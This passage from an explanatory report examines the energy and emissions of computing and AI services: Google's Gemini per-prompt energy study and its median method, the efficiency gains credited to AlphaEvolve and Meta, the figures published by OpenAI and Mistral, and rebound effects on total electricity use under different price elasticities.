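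At full load, the new mode handled 21% more requests than the default, so each request took 18% less processor time. This would save energy if the operator ran fewer servers as a result.

Damato's tests measured processor use, not power, and the two can change by very different amounts. Suppose eight cores handled the traffic, one for each queue on the network card. The rough power formula from the language experiments, which describes a different server, gives about 339 watts for eight busy cores and about 284 watts for eight cores averaging 29% use. The new mode would then cut processor use by 71% compared with constant polling, but processor energy by only about 16%. It would use about 2% more energy than default Linux at the same load.

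Polling doesn't always waste energy. The 2025 paper *Taming and Controlling Performance and Energy Trade-offs Automatically in Network Applications* measured energy directly, using a specialised operating system that polls constantly but can slow the processor's clock. Memcached's slowest responses became 27% faster, and its energy use fell by 35%. With a different program, which did more work for each request, polling often gave both the worst speed and the highest energy use. Much of the saving with memcached probably came from the specialised system rather than from polling itself, but the result shows that processor use alone isn't enough to judge which method is better.

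Karsten was more cautious than the headlines. In Network World's *Linux kernel tweak could cut data center power usage by up to 30%* (2025), he said the savings are biggest in comparison with constant polling in light traffic. The article adds that he couldn't yet quantify the energy benefit and that 30% was the best case. Two months later, Rice's *New Linux Code Could Reduce Data Centre Consumption by Five Percent* (2025) reported that there was still no concrete data on the effect. The 5% is a share of the energy used by all the world's data centres, while the 30% is a share of the energy used by the work that the change affects. For both to be true, that work would have to use a sixth of all data centre energy, and every operator would have to achieve the best case.

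That is unlikely, partly because the new mode is off by default. To turn it on, operators have to adjust both the program and a system setting, and Corbet expects that most people who run servers won't want to. The mode suits machines that run one program with heavy network traffic. Karsten told Network World that it makes no difference on a server shared by many small programs. But *Adaptive Interrupt Handling for High-Performance Network I/O in Linux and Virtualized Environments* (Shafiei, 2025) reports higher throughput and faster responses on rented virtual machines too.

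### Improvements that AI systems found

Companies with very large fleets of servers can benefit from changes too small to be worthwhile for others, and some now use AI to look for them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, uses Gemini models to rewrite part of a program, scores each new version with an automatic test, and starts the next round from the best ones. It requires a problem whose solutions can be scored reliably, such as improving computing efficiency.

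One of AlphaEvolve's targets was the software that assigns jobs to Google's servers. A server can run out of memory while some of its processor cores are still free, and those cores can't be used until a job finishes. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for placing jobs that leaves fewer resources stranded. According to Google DeepMind, the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

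This change saves capacity. The jobs use energy wherever they run, so fitting them onto fewer machines saves only the idle power of the machines no longer needed. On servers like the Intel one described at the start, where idle power is about half of full-load power, 0.7% fewer machines would mean roughly 0.5% less electricity. If Google fills the recovered space with new work instead, its total electricity use doesn't fall, although it may delay buying more servers.

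AlphaEvolve also made a matrix multiplication routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures are consistent if the routine took up around 5% of the training time. If the chips draw the same power as before, the shorter run uses about 1% less energy, which is a worthwhile saving on a large run.

Meta has automated more of the process. *Capacity Efficiency at Meta* (2026) describes AI agents that look for ways to make existing code more efficient, and others that investigate regressions, which are changes that have accidentally made a service use more computing. The company says the programme has recovered hundreds of megawatts of power.

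A hundred megawatts for a year is 0.88 terawatt-hours, which is a large amount of electricity. This power became available for other uses, and a growing company will normally use it, so Meta's consumption probably didn't fall by that much. Part of the total also comes from undoing regressions. Catching a bad change early is valuable because it prevents an increase in energy use, but it doesn't make the service more efficient than it was the month before. And because the total combines a great many changes, it can't be used to estimate what a typical one saves.

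### Which changes get reported

People rarely write up software changes that saved nothing, so the average published saving is higher than the average across all attempts. Nobody can calculate the difference without knowing how many attempts failed.

Measurement error makes this worse. If a team tries 20 changes that have no effect, and its measurements are typically off by 5% in either direction, the best of the 20 will appear to save about 9%. If the team reports only that one, readers will see a saving that doesn't exist. Measuring that change again would expose the mistake.

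The known faults used to test Magneton were also a selected group. Pan and colleagues collected them from bug reports, forums and blog posts, partly by searching for words such as "redundant", "inefficient" and "waste". This is a sensible way to test whether a tool can find faults, but it doesn't show how common they are. To find new faults, the researchers fed random inputs to popular software until they found large differences. One of these faults wasted 85.5% of the energy used by the task that triggered it, but that task may be rare.

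The largest improvements tend to come from the most wasteful programs. Removing all the waste makes a program that wastes 99% of its energy 100 times as efficient, but one that wastes 10% only about 1.1 times as efficient. The most wasteful code is also often in programs that use little electricity in total, because a company that spends millions on electricity for one program has usually had someone check it for waste. Google's 0.7% improvement came from software that its engineers had already been tuning for years, and it probably saves more electricity than most of the hundredfold improvements reported for small programs.

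Case reports can also miss savings. Magneton compares competing programs, so it can only find waste that at least one of them avoids. In the same kind of comparison, Ethereum's energy use before 2022 would have looked normal next to that of other blockchains that used proof of work.

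## Measurements from working data centres

Only the company that runs a large AI service can measure its energy use under real traffic, including idle machines and the mix of easy and hard requests. The most detailed account is Google's August 2025 study of its Gemini assistant, in which Elsworth and colleagues found the figure of 0.24 watt-hours per text prompt quoted earlier. Jae-Won Chung, who helps lead the ML.ENERGY project, called the study the most comprehensive analysis so far (Crownhart, 2025, *In a first, Google has released data on how much energy*).

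### How Google assigns energy to a prompt

Google can't meter a prompt separately because it shares its chips with many others. Instead, the researchers multiply the average power of whole machines by the time each was reserved for a model, including idle time. They multiply the result by the data centre's PUE, add up the energy over a day or longer, and divide by the number of prompts. They also count the energy used by helper models that classify, score or route prompts.

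Suppose 100 machines run one model and draw 2,000 watts each on average. In a day they use 4,800 kWh, or 5,232 kWh with a PUE of 1.09. If they answer 20 million prompts, each prompt uses 0.26 watt-hours. Now suppose only 10 million prompts arrive, and the machines' average power falls to 1,500 watts because they are idle more of the time. Each prompt then uses 0.39 watt-hours, 50% more, with the same model and code. Most laboratory benchmarks miss this effect because they keep the chip busy.

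The study leaves out training, data storage, users' devices and the internet outside Google's data centres. It also leaves out the network inside them, which Elsworth and colleagues consider negligible for text. In *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, Mytton points out that they give no number for this. He adds that the study covers only the Gemini app, not the AI answers in Google Search or the models that Google rents to other companies. He also says it's unclear whether the study covers data centres that other firms run for Google.

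### From 0.10 to 0.24 watt-hours

Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrow figure of 0.10 watt-hours, to imitate a typical benchmark. It counts only the AI chips while they are working, and only at the most efficient tenth of sites. The study gives the other components for those sites too:

| Component | Most efficient sites, Wh | Whole fleet, Wh |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips while active | 0.10 | 0.14 |
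| Host processors and memory | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cooling and power conversion | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Sum | 0.17 | 0.24 |

The narrow figure is the top number in the first column, and the broad figure is the bottom number in the second. They differ by 0.14 watt-hours, of which 0.04 comes from including ordinary sites and 0.10 from including other equipment and idle time.

The site effect may not be due to efficiency alone. Google picked the sites with the lowest energy per prompt, and some of them may have received easier prompts or run smaller models.

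The paper's emissions figure for the narrow method seems to mix the two boundaries. It gives 0.016 grams from electricity. At Google's 94 grams per kWh, that corresponds to 0.17 watt-hours rather than 0.10.

Across the fleet, total energy is about 1.7 times the energy used by the active chips. Journalists at MIT Technology Review had earlier estimated total energy by doubling chip-only measurements, a factor fairly close to this one. The ratio would be higher for an operator with less heavily used machines or less efficient cooling.

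### The median is a model's average

Google's "median" of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt is the average for one model, not the energy of the middle prompt. Google calculates the average energy per prompt for each model, ranks the models from lowest to highest, and adds up their prompts in that order until it reaches half of all prompts. It then reports the average for the model at that point as the median.

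This number can jump when Google changes which model answers most people. Suppose a service has a small model that averages 0.2 watt-hours per prompt and a large one that averages 5, and the operator moves a tenth of all prompts from the large one to the small one:

| | Prompts to small model | Prompts to large model | Median by Google's method, Wh | True average, Wh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45% | 55% | 5.0 | 2.84 |
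| After | 55% | 45% | 0.2 | 2.36 |

The median falls 25-fold, while the total energy falls by only 17%. Neither model has become any more efficient.

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few prompts, either very long ones or ones sent to models with few users, use a disproportionate amount of energy. These outliers also change a lot over time, which would make the mean fluctuate. The median is a reasonable choice for estimating how much energy a typical user's prompt uses. Mytton calls the choice pragmatic but wants Google to also publish percentiles and energy per token.

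The median is much less useful for estimating what Gemini uses in total, which requires the average and the number of prompts, neither of which Google published. In the example above, multiplying the later median by the number of prompts would give less than a tenth of the true total. Crownhart described the number of daily queries as a major unknown, and The Decoder objected that the small figure for a single prompt distracts from the billions that people send. Google's total electricity use rose by 37% in 2025, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

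Google also does not give the length of the typical prompt and answer. Shaolei Ren, who studies AI's water use at the University of California, Riverside, made this point to Calma in *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*. He also objected that Google compares its median with earlier estimates based on averages, which would normally be higher even for the same service.

Requests that use far more energy than the median could greatly raise the average. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, gave Crownhart the example of feeding Gemini dozens of books and asking for a detailed synopsis. The study covers only text, so it leaves out images and video. Generating the most energy-intensive video in Chung and colleagues' laboratory tests used 322 watt-hours, as much as about 1,300 median Gemini prompts. If one request in 1,300 produced a video like that, the average energy per request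 would roughly double, while the median would hardly change.

### The 33-fold fall

Google reports that the median fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. A later company paper, *AI’s Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)* (Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), gives the May 2024 median as 7.91 watt-hours.

Elsworth and colleagues attribute the fall to software, with better models contributing a factor of 23 and better use of the machines a factor of 1.4. Google keeps machines busier by moving models between them in near real time as demand changes. By May 2025 idle machines accounted for only about 10% of the energy per prompt, so eliminating idle time would save little more, although fuller batches could still help.

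The factor of 23 is harder to interpret. The paper lists distillation, mixture of experts, quantization and speculative decoding among the likely causes, and all four save energy in laboratory experiments. But the paper doesn't give the contribution of each, and some of the gains it lists can't have occurred within a single year. One is a 10- to 100-fold gain from the Transformer architecture over its predecessors, which Gemini would have had from the start. Another is a 10- to 100-fold cut in computation from mixture of experts. In Chung and colleagues' measurements, a roughly tenfold cut in arithmetic reduced energy by a factor of only 3.6.

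A change of default model could explain much of the 23-fold gain. Google uses its large models to train smaller ones, Flash and Flash-Lite, which need less computation. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports that environmental impact is roughly proportional to model size for the same number of tokens. If the median prompt moved to a model a tenth of the size, its impact would fall about tenfold from that change alone, and other improvements would need to account for only a further factor of 2.3.

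This would still be a real saving if the small model did the job equally well. Vahdat and colleagues say that responses improved over the year, but they give no measure of quality for the models behind the two medians. Google also did not hold the prompts fixed, so people may have asked for different things in 2025, and the answers may have been longer or shorter.

Elsworth and colleagues attribute the whole 33-fold fall to software, but the same list of causes includes better chips. The two software factors multiply to 32, which leaves almost nothing for hardware. Either Google's chips hardly improved the figure that year, or the factor of 23 includes their effect. The second seems more likely, because moving a model to a newer chip lowers its measured energy per prompt, and the researchers don't describe any step that would separate the effect of chips from that of software.

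A change of chips could explain much of the 33-fold fall. According to Vahdat and colleagues, Google's Ironwood chip has 3.7 times lower lifetime emissions per operation than the TPU v5p. If the median prompt had moved between chips whose energy use differed by that much, software would account for only a ninefold fall. Google hasn't published which chips served the median prompt in either month.

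The size of the fall also depends on an unusually high starting point. The median Gemini prompt in May 2024 used 7.91 watt-hours, more than any of the outside estimates that Elsworth and colleagues review. These include about 3 watt-hours for GPT-3.5, 0.3 for GPT-4o, and 4 for BLOOM, an older model with 176 billion parameters that researchers ran without batching, so it answered one request at a time. The Gemini prompt used about twice as much energy as BLOOM did. A service that started at 3 watt-hours and reached the same 0.24 would have improved by a factor of 12.5.

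Google measured real machines and counted idle time in both years, so the study is strong evidence that serving a typical Gemini text prompt took far less energy in 2025 than a year before. It only weakly supports the idea that programmers made the same service 33 times as efficient. Other companies shouldn't expect a similar gain unless they start from a similar position.

### Emissions counted two ways

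Elsworth and colleagues, who use market-based accounting, report that emissions fell more than energy use, 44-fold compared with 33-fold. At the 2024 rates given earlier, the electricity for the May 2025 prompt accounts for 0.023 grams under market-based accounting (94 grams per kWh) or 0.083 grams under location-based accounting (345 grams per kWh). Emissions from making the hardware, plus a small amount from Google's own fuel use, add 0.010 grams. The market-based total is 0.033 grams, and the location-based total is nearly three times as much, at 0.093 grams.

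The same calculation works for May 2024, using the 2023 rates of 135 and 366 grams per kWh. The Decoder read that month's two market-based components off the paper's graph as 1.07 and 0.36 grams. The first matches 7.91 watt-hours at 135 grams per kWh.

| Per median prompt | May 2024 | May 2025 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 7.91 Wh | 0.24 Wh | 33-fold |
| Electricity emissions, market-based | 1.07 g | 0.023 g | 47-fold |
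| Electricity emissions, location-based | 2.90 g | 0.083 g | 35-fold |
| Hardware and fuel | 0.36 g | 0.010 g | 36-fold |
| Total, market-based | 1.43 g | 0.033 g | 44-fold |
| Total, location-based | 3.26 g | 0.093 g | 35-fold |

With location-based accounting, emissions fell by almost the same factor as energy, because the local grids became only 6% cleaner per kWh. The market-based rate, which subtracts Google's clean-energy purchases, fell by 30%. This was a drop of 41 grams per kWh, of which 21 came from cleaner grids or locations and 20 from additional clean-energy purchases. The percentage is much larger because earlier purchases had already made the starting rate low, so each gram removed was a larger share of it.

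Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao, the founder of Digiconomist, told Calma that Google should also have reported location-based emissions, in line with the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the main international standard for such accounts. Mytton finds the market-based figure justifiable for a worldwide fleet, but agrees that the location-based one would be useful. Google's paper gives the location-based rates, so readers can work out the electricity emissions themselves. The omission of prompt lengths is more serious because readers can't work those out.

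The two researchers also criticised Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres of water per prompt, about five drops. It covers only the water that evaporates in cooling the data centres. According to Calma, most of a data centre's water consumption occurs at the power stations that supply it. Google says its figure is orders of magnitude below earlier estimates, which reached 50 millilitres, but Ren's estimate includes the water used by power stations.

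Masley, in *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, replied that Calma's headline would leave readers thinking that a prompt uses a worrying amount of water. Google's comparison is unfair because the boundaries differ, but Masley also has a point, since even the 50 millilitres is only a few tablespoons. A spokesperson told Calma that Google was open to submitting the paper for peer review, but the company declined to answer her other questions on the record.

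### OpenAI and Mistral

Two other AI companies published figures in the summer of 2025. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours. Elsworth and colleagues note that he did not explain how OpenAI arrived at the number or which equipment it covers. The French company Mistral AI published a summary of a life-cycle assessment, a study that follows a product from the manufacture of its hardware onwards.

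| | Google Gemini | OpenAI ChatGPT | Mistral Le Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt | Average query | 400-token response |
| Energy | 0.24 Wh | 0.34 Wh | Not given |
| Emissions | 0.03 g | Not given | 1.14 g |
| Electricity accounting | Market-based | Not given | Location-based |
| Hardware manufacture | Included in emissions | Not given | Included |
| Outside review | None | Not given | Two consultancies |

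Either ChatGPT or Gemini could be the more efficient service, even though ChatGPT's figure is about 40% higher. If OpenAI counted only its active chips, applying Google's ratio of 1.7 would raise ChatGPT's figure to about 0.58 watt-hours. If OpenAI counted everything, ChatGPT's median could be below Gemini's 0.24 watt-hours, because OpenAI reported an average, which heavy requests raise more than a median. The two services' answers may also differ in length, and neither company has published those lengths.

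Mistral's figure of 1.14 grams is about 35 times Google's 0.033 grams. With location-based accounting for both, the ratio falls to about 12, so nearly two-thirds of the apparent gap comes from Google's clean-energy contracts. The remaining twelvefold gap could be due to Mistral's larger model, longer answers, dirtier electricity or fuller count of hardware emissions.

The missing energy figure can't be calculated from the emissions either. If all 1.14 grams came from electricity, the response would use 2.6 watt-hours at the world average of 435 grams per kWh, or 6.7 at the European Union's average of 170. The true figure for a given grid would be lower because part of the emissions comes from manufacturing, but Mistral AI doesn't publish how much.

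The hardware part is also the least certain. Mistral AI calls the study a first approximation because no reliable inventory of the emissions from making GPUs existed, so the assessors had to estimate them. In *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI*, Carbone 4, the consultancy that carried out the assessment, asks NVIDIA and other suppliers for better data.

Mistral's assessment includes training, which Google's leaves out. Training the Mistral Large 2 model and running it for 18 months caused 20,400 tonnes of emissions. At 1.14 grams per response, that is equivalent to about 18 billion responses, or 33 million a day over the whole period. If people used the model less than that, the remaining emissions came from training or other work that the figure per response doesn't cover. Estimating whether training adds much to the emissions of each Gemini prompt would require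 the total number of prompts, which Google hasn't released.

The companies' figures are more useful for a rough sense of scale than for a ranking. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, compares the figures from Google and OpenAI with Epoch AI's outside estimate of 0.3 watt-hours for GPT-4o and concludes that an ordinary chatbot answer takes about a third of a watt-hour. That is reasonable for a short text exchange in 2025, but it is a poor guide to the energy used by long reasoning, AI agents or video.

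### Newer figures for Gemini

Google was still using the May 2025 result more than a year later. Vahdat and colleagues repeated it in April 2026, noting in an endnote that the energy per prompt may change with new models and user behaviour and that no independent third party had verified the data. Google's web page *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* makes the same comparison between May 2024 and May 2025, though it includes other data for the whole of 2025. *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026) still discussed the original water figure in November 2026.

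The closest thing to an update of the energy study is a cost figure. In remarks for Google's *Q4 earnings call*, the company's chief executive said that it had cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% over 2025, a 4.5-fold fall, through improvements to models, efficiency and utilisation. That period overlaps with the energy study for only five months, and the figure can't be converted into watt-hours because costs include chips and buildings as well as electricity. The "unit" may also be a token rather than a prompt, in which case longer answers could cancel part of the saving for each user.

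Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reports that the cost of a response in AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of Google Search, was at its lowest since launch. The company credits engineering and hardware, but gives no energy figure.

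## Whether cheaper computing raises demand

Google's 33-fold cut in the electricity used by the median Gemini prompt lowers the company's total electricity use only if the cut outpaces growth in demand. The cut can itself cause some of that growth, because a company that spends less on each prompt can lower its prices, give more away or offer a better model for the same money.

### Kinds of rebound

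If better code is expected to save 100 kWh but extra use consumes 30 kWh, the rebound is 30%. Direct rebound is extra use of the service that became cheaper. A law firm that pays half as much for document summaries may order more of them. Indirect rebound comes from spending the money saved on other things, which for the firm may be flights or a bigger office. Economy-wide rebound comes from changes in other prices and industries. For example, cheaper summaries might lower the cost of bringing lawsuits, which would lead to more of them.

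The Jevons paradox is a rebound of more than 100%, which means total resource use rises. William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865 using the example of British coal. More efficient steam engines made factory goods and transport cheaper, people bought more of both, and Britain burned more coal (Hull and Sattath, 2026, *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*).

### The break-even point

The size of the direct rebound depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in use for each 1% fall in price. Suppose the elasticity is a constant, ε, and the price of a request falls in proportion to the energy it uses. If energy per request falls to a fraction *r* of its old value, the price does too, and the number of requests is multiplied by *r*^(−ε). Multiplying requests by energy per request gives

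*new total energy ÷ old total energy = r^(−ε) × r = r^(1−ε)*

If a whole service became 33 times as efficient, *r* would be 1/33:

| Elasticity | Requests multiplied by | Total energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 33 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 66 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 190 | 5.7 |

Total energy use stays the same when the elasticity of demand is 1 and rises when it is higher. When it is lower, total energy use falls, but by less than the saving per request would suggest.

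A modest error in the elasticity matters much more when the efficiency gain is large. If energy per request halves, total energy use becomes 0.71 times the original at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.15 times at an elasticity of 1.2. If energy per request falls 33-fold, the totals at those two elasticities differ by a factor of nearly 12.

Hull and Sattath found a similar threshold in a proposal for cryptocurrencies. Under "proof of useful work", miners would do calculations that somebody needs, such as matrix multiplications, instead of the pointless puzzles that Ethereum abandoned. The mining reward then subsidizes useful computing, which lowers its price. In one of their examples, mining initially uses a quarter as much electricity as the market for useful computing, and the elasticity starts at 3. The price of useful computing falls by a sixth and customers buy 50% more of it. Replacing the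 puzzles therefore raises total electricity use by 20%.

### When prices don't follow energy

The formula assumes that operators pass the whole saving on to customers, but electricity is only part of what a request costs. Suppose it makes up 20% of the cost, and the rest, mostly chips and buildings, depends on machine time. A change that halves a program's power without making it faster cuts the cost by only 10%. With an elasticity of 1.2, requests rise by 13% and total energy falls by 43%. A change that halves the running time halves both the energy and the whole cost of each request. Requests then rise to 2.3 times their earlier number, and total energy goes up by 15%.

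Two changes that save the same energy per request can therefore have opposite effects on total energy use. Changes that free machine time, such as larger batches and smaller models, carry a much greater risk of rebound than lowering a chip's power limit.

Hull and Sattath make a related adjustment for electricity's share of costs. If electricity accounts for 80% of the cost of mining but only 40% of the cost of useful computing, the break-even elasticity in their example rises from 1.25 to 3, and total electricity use stays the same instead of rising.

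Companies also don't adjust prices every time their costs change. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) tracked models sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among hundreds of language models and pay by the token. In a typical month, fewer than 5% of closed models (those whose makers keep the parameters private) changed price. Prices adjusted for quality still fell by about 70% a year, because new models offered more for the money. When a company cuts the cost of running a model, customers may therefore not benefit until the next model comes out.

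Price cuts can also be larger than the savings behind them. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the list price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of three new models, by 80%. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* says improvements to its GPU code helped cut the cost of serving a model by 20%. Other savings may have contributed to the price cut, or OpenAI may have accepted a lower profit to win customers. In *There's not enough AI*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz called the price cut "either a market-capture push or a fundamental cost breakthrough".

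A free chatbot stays free for its users when computing gets cheaper, so any rebound depends on what the company does. It might raise the daily limit on questions, make a larger model the default, or add AI answers to search pages without users requesting them.

When chips are scarce and customers are waiting for machines, electricity use depends on how many chips are running, and the elasticity of demand hardly matters. Tunguz quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that cloud GPUs are sold out.

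### Estimates for language models

The most careful estimate comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). The paper also uses data from OpenRouter, where several companies often run the same open model at different prices. It compares the number of tokens each company processes per day with the company's price, controlling for speed, delay and maximum prompt length, using 32,539 daily observations.

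Comparing all companies and models on the same day gave an elasticity of 0.55. This is probably too low, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more users. Comparing only companies that run the same model gave 1.08. The researchers' preferred estimate, which also accounts for any lasting advantage a company has in running a particular model, was 1.11. It has a standard error of 0.22 and a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so the true elasticity could be above or below the break-even point.

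Even an elasticity clearly above 1 would not establish a Jevons paradox here, because some of the response comes from customers switching companies. Suppose two companies each serve 100 requests, and one cuts its price by 10%. It gains 11 requests, 8 from its rival and 3 new. Its own elasticity is 1.1, but total requests rise only from 200 to 203. If both cut their prices by 10%, each gains only 3 new requests, so the elasticity of the whole market is 0.3.

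OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy. Its software can choose the company for the customer, partly by price, so Demirer and colleagues may have measured the software's choices as well as people's. Zhang and colleagues consider OpenRouter's buyers the most sensitive to price and capability. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that OpenRouter has just under 1% of the market for running language models, so growth there could also come from customers who used to buy elsewhere.

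Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity of the whole market is substantially smaller than their estimate and that a Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run. They are right to adjust the estimate downward, but they do not measure by how much. A later version by three of the four researchers, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. None of the four findings listed in its abstract is about elasticity or the Jevons paradox.

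*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found a much lower figure. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. The paper describes demand as inelastic.

That slope is weak evidence of how use would change if a given model became cheaper, because it compares models of very different quality. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 38 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B, a small older model, and people used it roughly 9,000 times as much, but that doesn't mean raising Qwen's price would make it popular.

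Aubakirova and colleagues also see "some evidence" of a Jevons paradox, because developers put cheap, capable models such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash into many more products and total use rose sharply. They don't claim to have tested for cause and effect. More tokens don't necessarily mean more energy, since a cheap model may use much less energy per token.

### The GPT-5.6 discounts

OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* covers a more direct test, a 50% discount on two of OpenAI's new models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026. OpenAI cut its own list prices three days after the discount began, which brought the total reduction to 60% for Terra and 90% for Luna.

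Daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold. Use of Sol, which was released on the same day as the other two models but not discounted at the time, rose by only 11%. If the discounts caused all of the growth in Terra and Luna use, the price elasticity of demand was about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna.

Switching accounts for much of this too. Terra and Luna's share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and OpenRouter estimates that about three quarters of the gain came from other developers' models. But shares add up to 100%, so one model's gain would appear as another's loss even if every extra token were new use. Most large developers' token counts rose during the discount, though Anthropic's did not. The published figures imply that total use of the platform rose by roughly 5% to 30%. Some of that increase would have happened anyway because the platform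 was growing fast, and some may have come from customers who would otherwise have bought directly from OpenAI.

The models were also less than three weeks old when the discount began, and use of models that new often grows without a price cut. Use of Sol rose only slightly, which suggests that this effect was minor, but cheap models may not follow the same pattern as an expensive one.

Both models doubled in price when the discount ended, yet their average daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the discount. About a third of the customers who had used Terra or Luna during the discount kept using them. OpenRouter said that the higher total was "mostly thanks to a few whales", meaning very large customers. A simple before-and-after comparison can therefore reveal little about how price affects demand, because a few such customers can outweigh the response of everyone else,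 in either direction.

### Estimates for cloud computing

Researchers have studied ordinary rented computers for longer, and Hull and Sattath list three estimates. Jiang, Lee and Zomaya estimated in 2013 that the elasticity of demand for Amazon's early cloud service was 1.2. In a 2026 paper, Jin, Peng and Wang found average elasticities between about 0.63 and 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines. Brand and colleagues estimated about 0.5 in 2025 for a market where customers choose between guaranteed machines and cheaper ones that the operator can take back.

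The later estimates suggest that total energy use would fall after an efficiency gain, while the earliest suggests it would rise. Demand may have been more elastic in 2013 because many companies had not yet moved their computing to the cloud, so a lower price could bring in new customers. AI may now be at a similar stage. However, when the price of one kind of virtual machine changes, some of the measured change in demand probably comes from customers switching between kinds, so demand for cloud computing as a whole could be less elastic than any of these estimates suggest.

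### New uses take time

Price studies that follow changes over days or weeks mostly capture customers adjusting what they already do. If a lower price leads a company to use a language model in customer service for the first time, the company may take a year to choose a product, test it and retrain its staff, and by then the price has changed several times.

Some uses appear only once the price falls below a threshold. Suppose an AI agent needs 2 million tokens to check a contract, and the check is worth $5 to the customer. At $10 per million tokens, the check costs $20 and nobody orders it. At $5 per million, it costs $10 and still nobody orders it, so a researcher who studied that price cut would find no change in demand. At $1 per million, it costs $2, and every firm with contracts to check might want it.

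Demirer and colleagues accept that effects could be larger over longer periods and point to the enormous growth in token use. But this growth does not measure long-run elasticity, because models also became more capable over the same period and more people learned how to use them. Demand would have grown for those reasons even if prices had stayed the same.

Studies of new models do not settle how much of the growth is new use rather than switching between models. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), Fradkin found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly took users from the previous Sonnet, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gained users without similar models visibly losing them, which suggested that the market was expanding. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues later found that most major releases produced no unusual jump in total tokens on OpenRouter above the existing trend. The exception was xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a coding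 model.

### Longer answers and larger models

Customers can also respond to cheaper tokens by using more of them for each request. If energy per token falls tenfold but each request uses ten times as many tokens, for example because the model reasons for longer, each request uses as much energy as before. A study that counted only requests would miss this rebound.

The formula still works if the elasticity covers growth in both the number of requests and the length of answers. Suppose a 1% fall in the price of a token leads to 0.5% more requests and makes each answer 0.6% longer. Together these give an elasticity of about 1.1, so cutting the energy per token by a factor of 33 raises total energy use by about 42%. Neither effect alone would cause a Jevons paradox.

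Customers can also spend the saving on a better model, which even a count of tokens would not show. Demirer and colleagues report that the lowest price for a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid hardly changed in 2025, staying near $1 per million tokens for prompts and between about $2 and $4 for answers, while the median capability of the models they used rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a benchmark index. The journal version of the paper, quoted in asator's *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, describes firms as "upgrading to more capable models as prices fall".

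This pattern fits a market in which customers keep spending the same amount per token and get better models for it. It is only weak evidence about energy use, because prices also include profits and the cost of chips, and better training can make a model more capable without making it larger. Prices have risen at the expensive end. According to Tunguz, the price of Google's best model went from $1.50 to $12 per million output tokens over four generations.

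Whether this counts as rebound depends on the definition of a use, though the emissions are the same either way. A customer who gets a correct proof instead of a rough sketch has bought a different service, so an economist might attribute the extra energy to higher quality.

### The dispute over AI

Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, expect developers to reinvest nearly all efficiency gains. But they note that between 2010 and 2018, computation in data centres grew by 550% while the centres' electricity use grew by only about 6%. They attribute this to efficiency gains and to demand for each new service eventually levelling off, since people can watch only so much video.

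They argue that neither brake will work as well for AI models that reason at length. Cooling and power delivery in large data centres have little waste left to remove, and chips are getting harder to improve. Reasoning models also keep improving with more computation, both in training and when answering. They think even a tenfold gain in hardware and a thousandfold gain in software would probably go into deeper reasoning and wider use.

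Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford have argued that a narrow focus on efficiency overlooks rebound effects and the potential for computing demand to outgrow efficiency gains. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites work by Luccioni and colleagues on both points. Schön and colleagues want governments to require assessments of a model's wider environmental effects before its release, rather than rely on more efficient algorithms.

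In the history that Wiesner and colleagues cite, computation grew 6.5-fold and energy per computation fell about 6.1-fold. If prices had fallen in proportion and caused all of the growth, the elasticity would have been about 1.03, close to the break-even point of 1. Smartphones and streaming also created demand for reasons other than price, so the true elasticity was probably lower. Electricity use was stable in those years because the growth in computation happened to offset the efficiency gain, so its stability does not show that demand was unresponsive to price.

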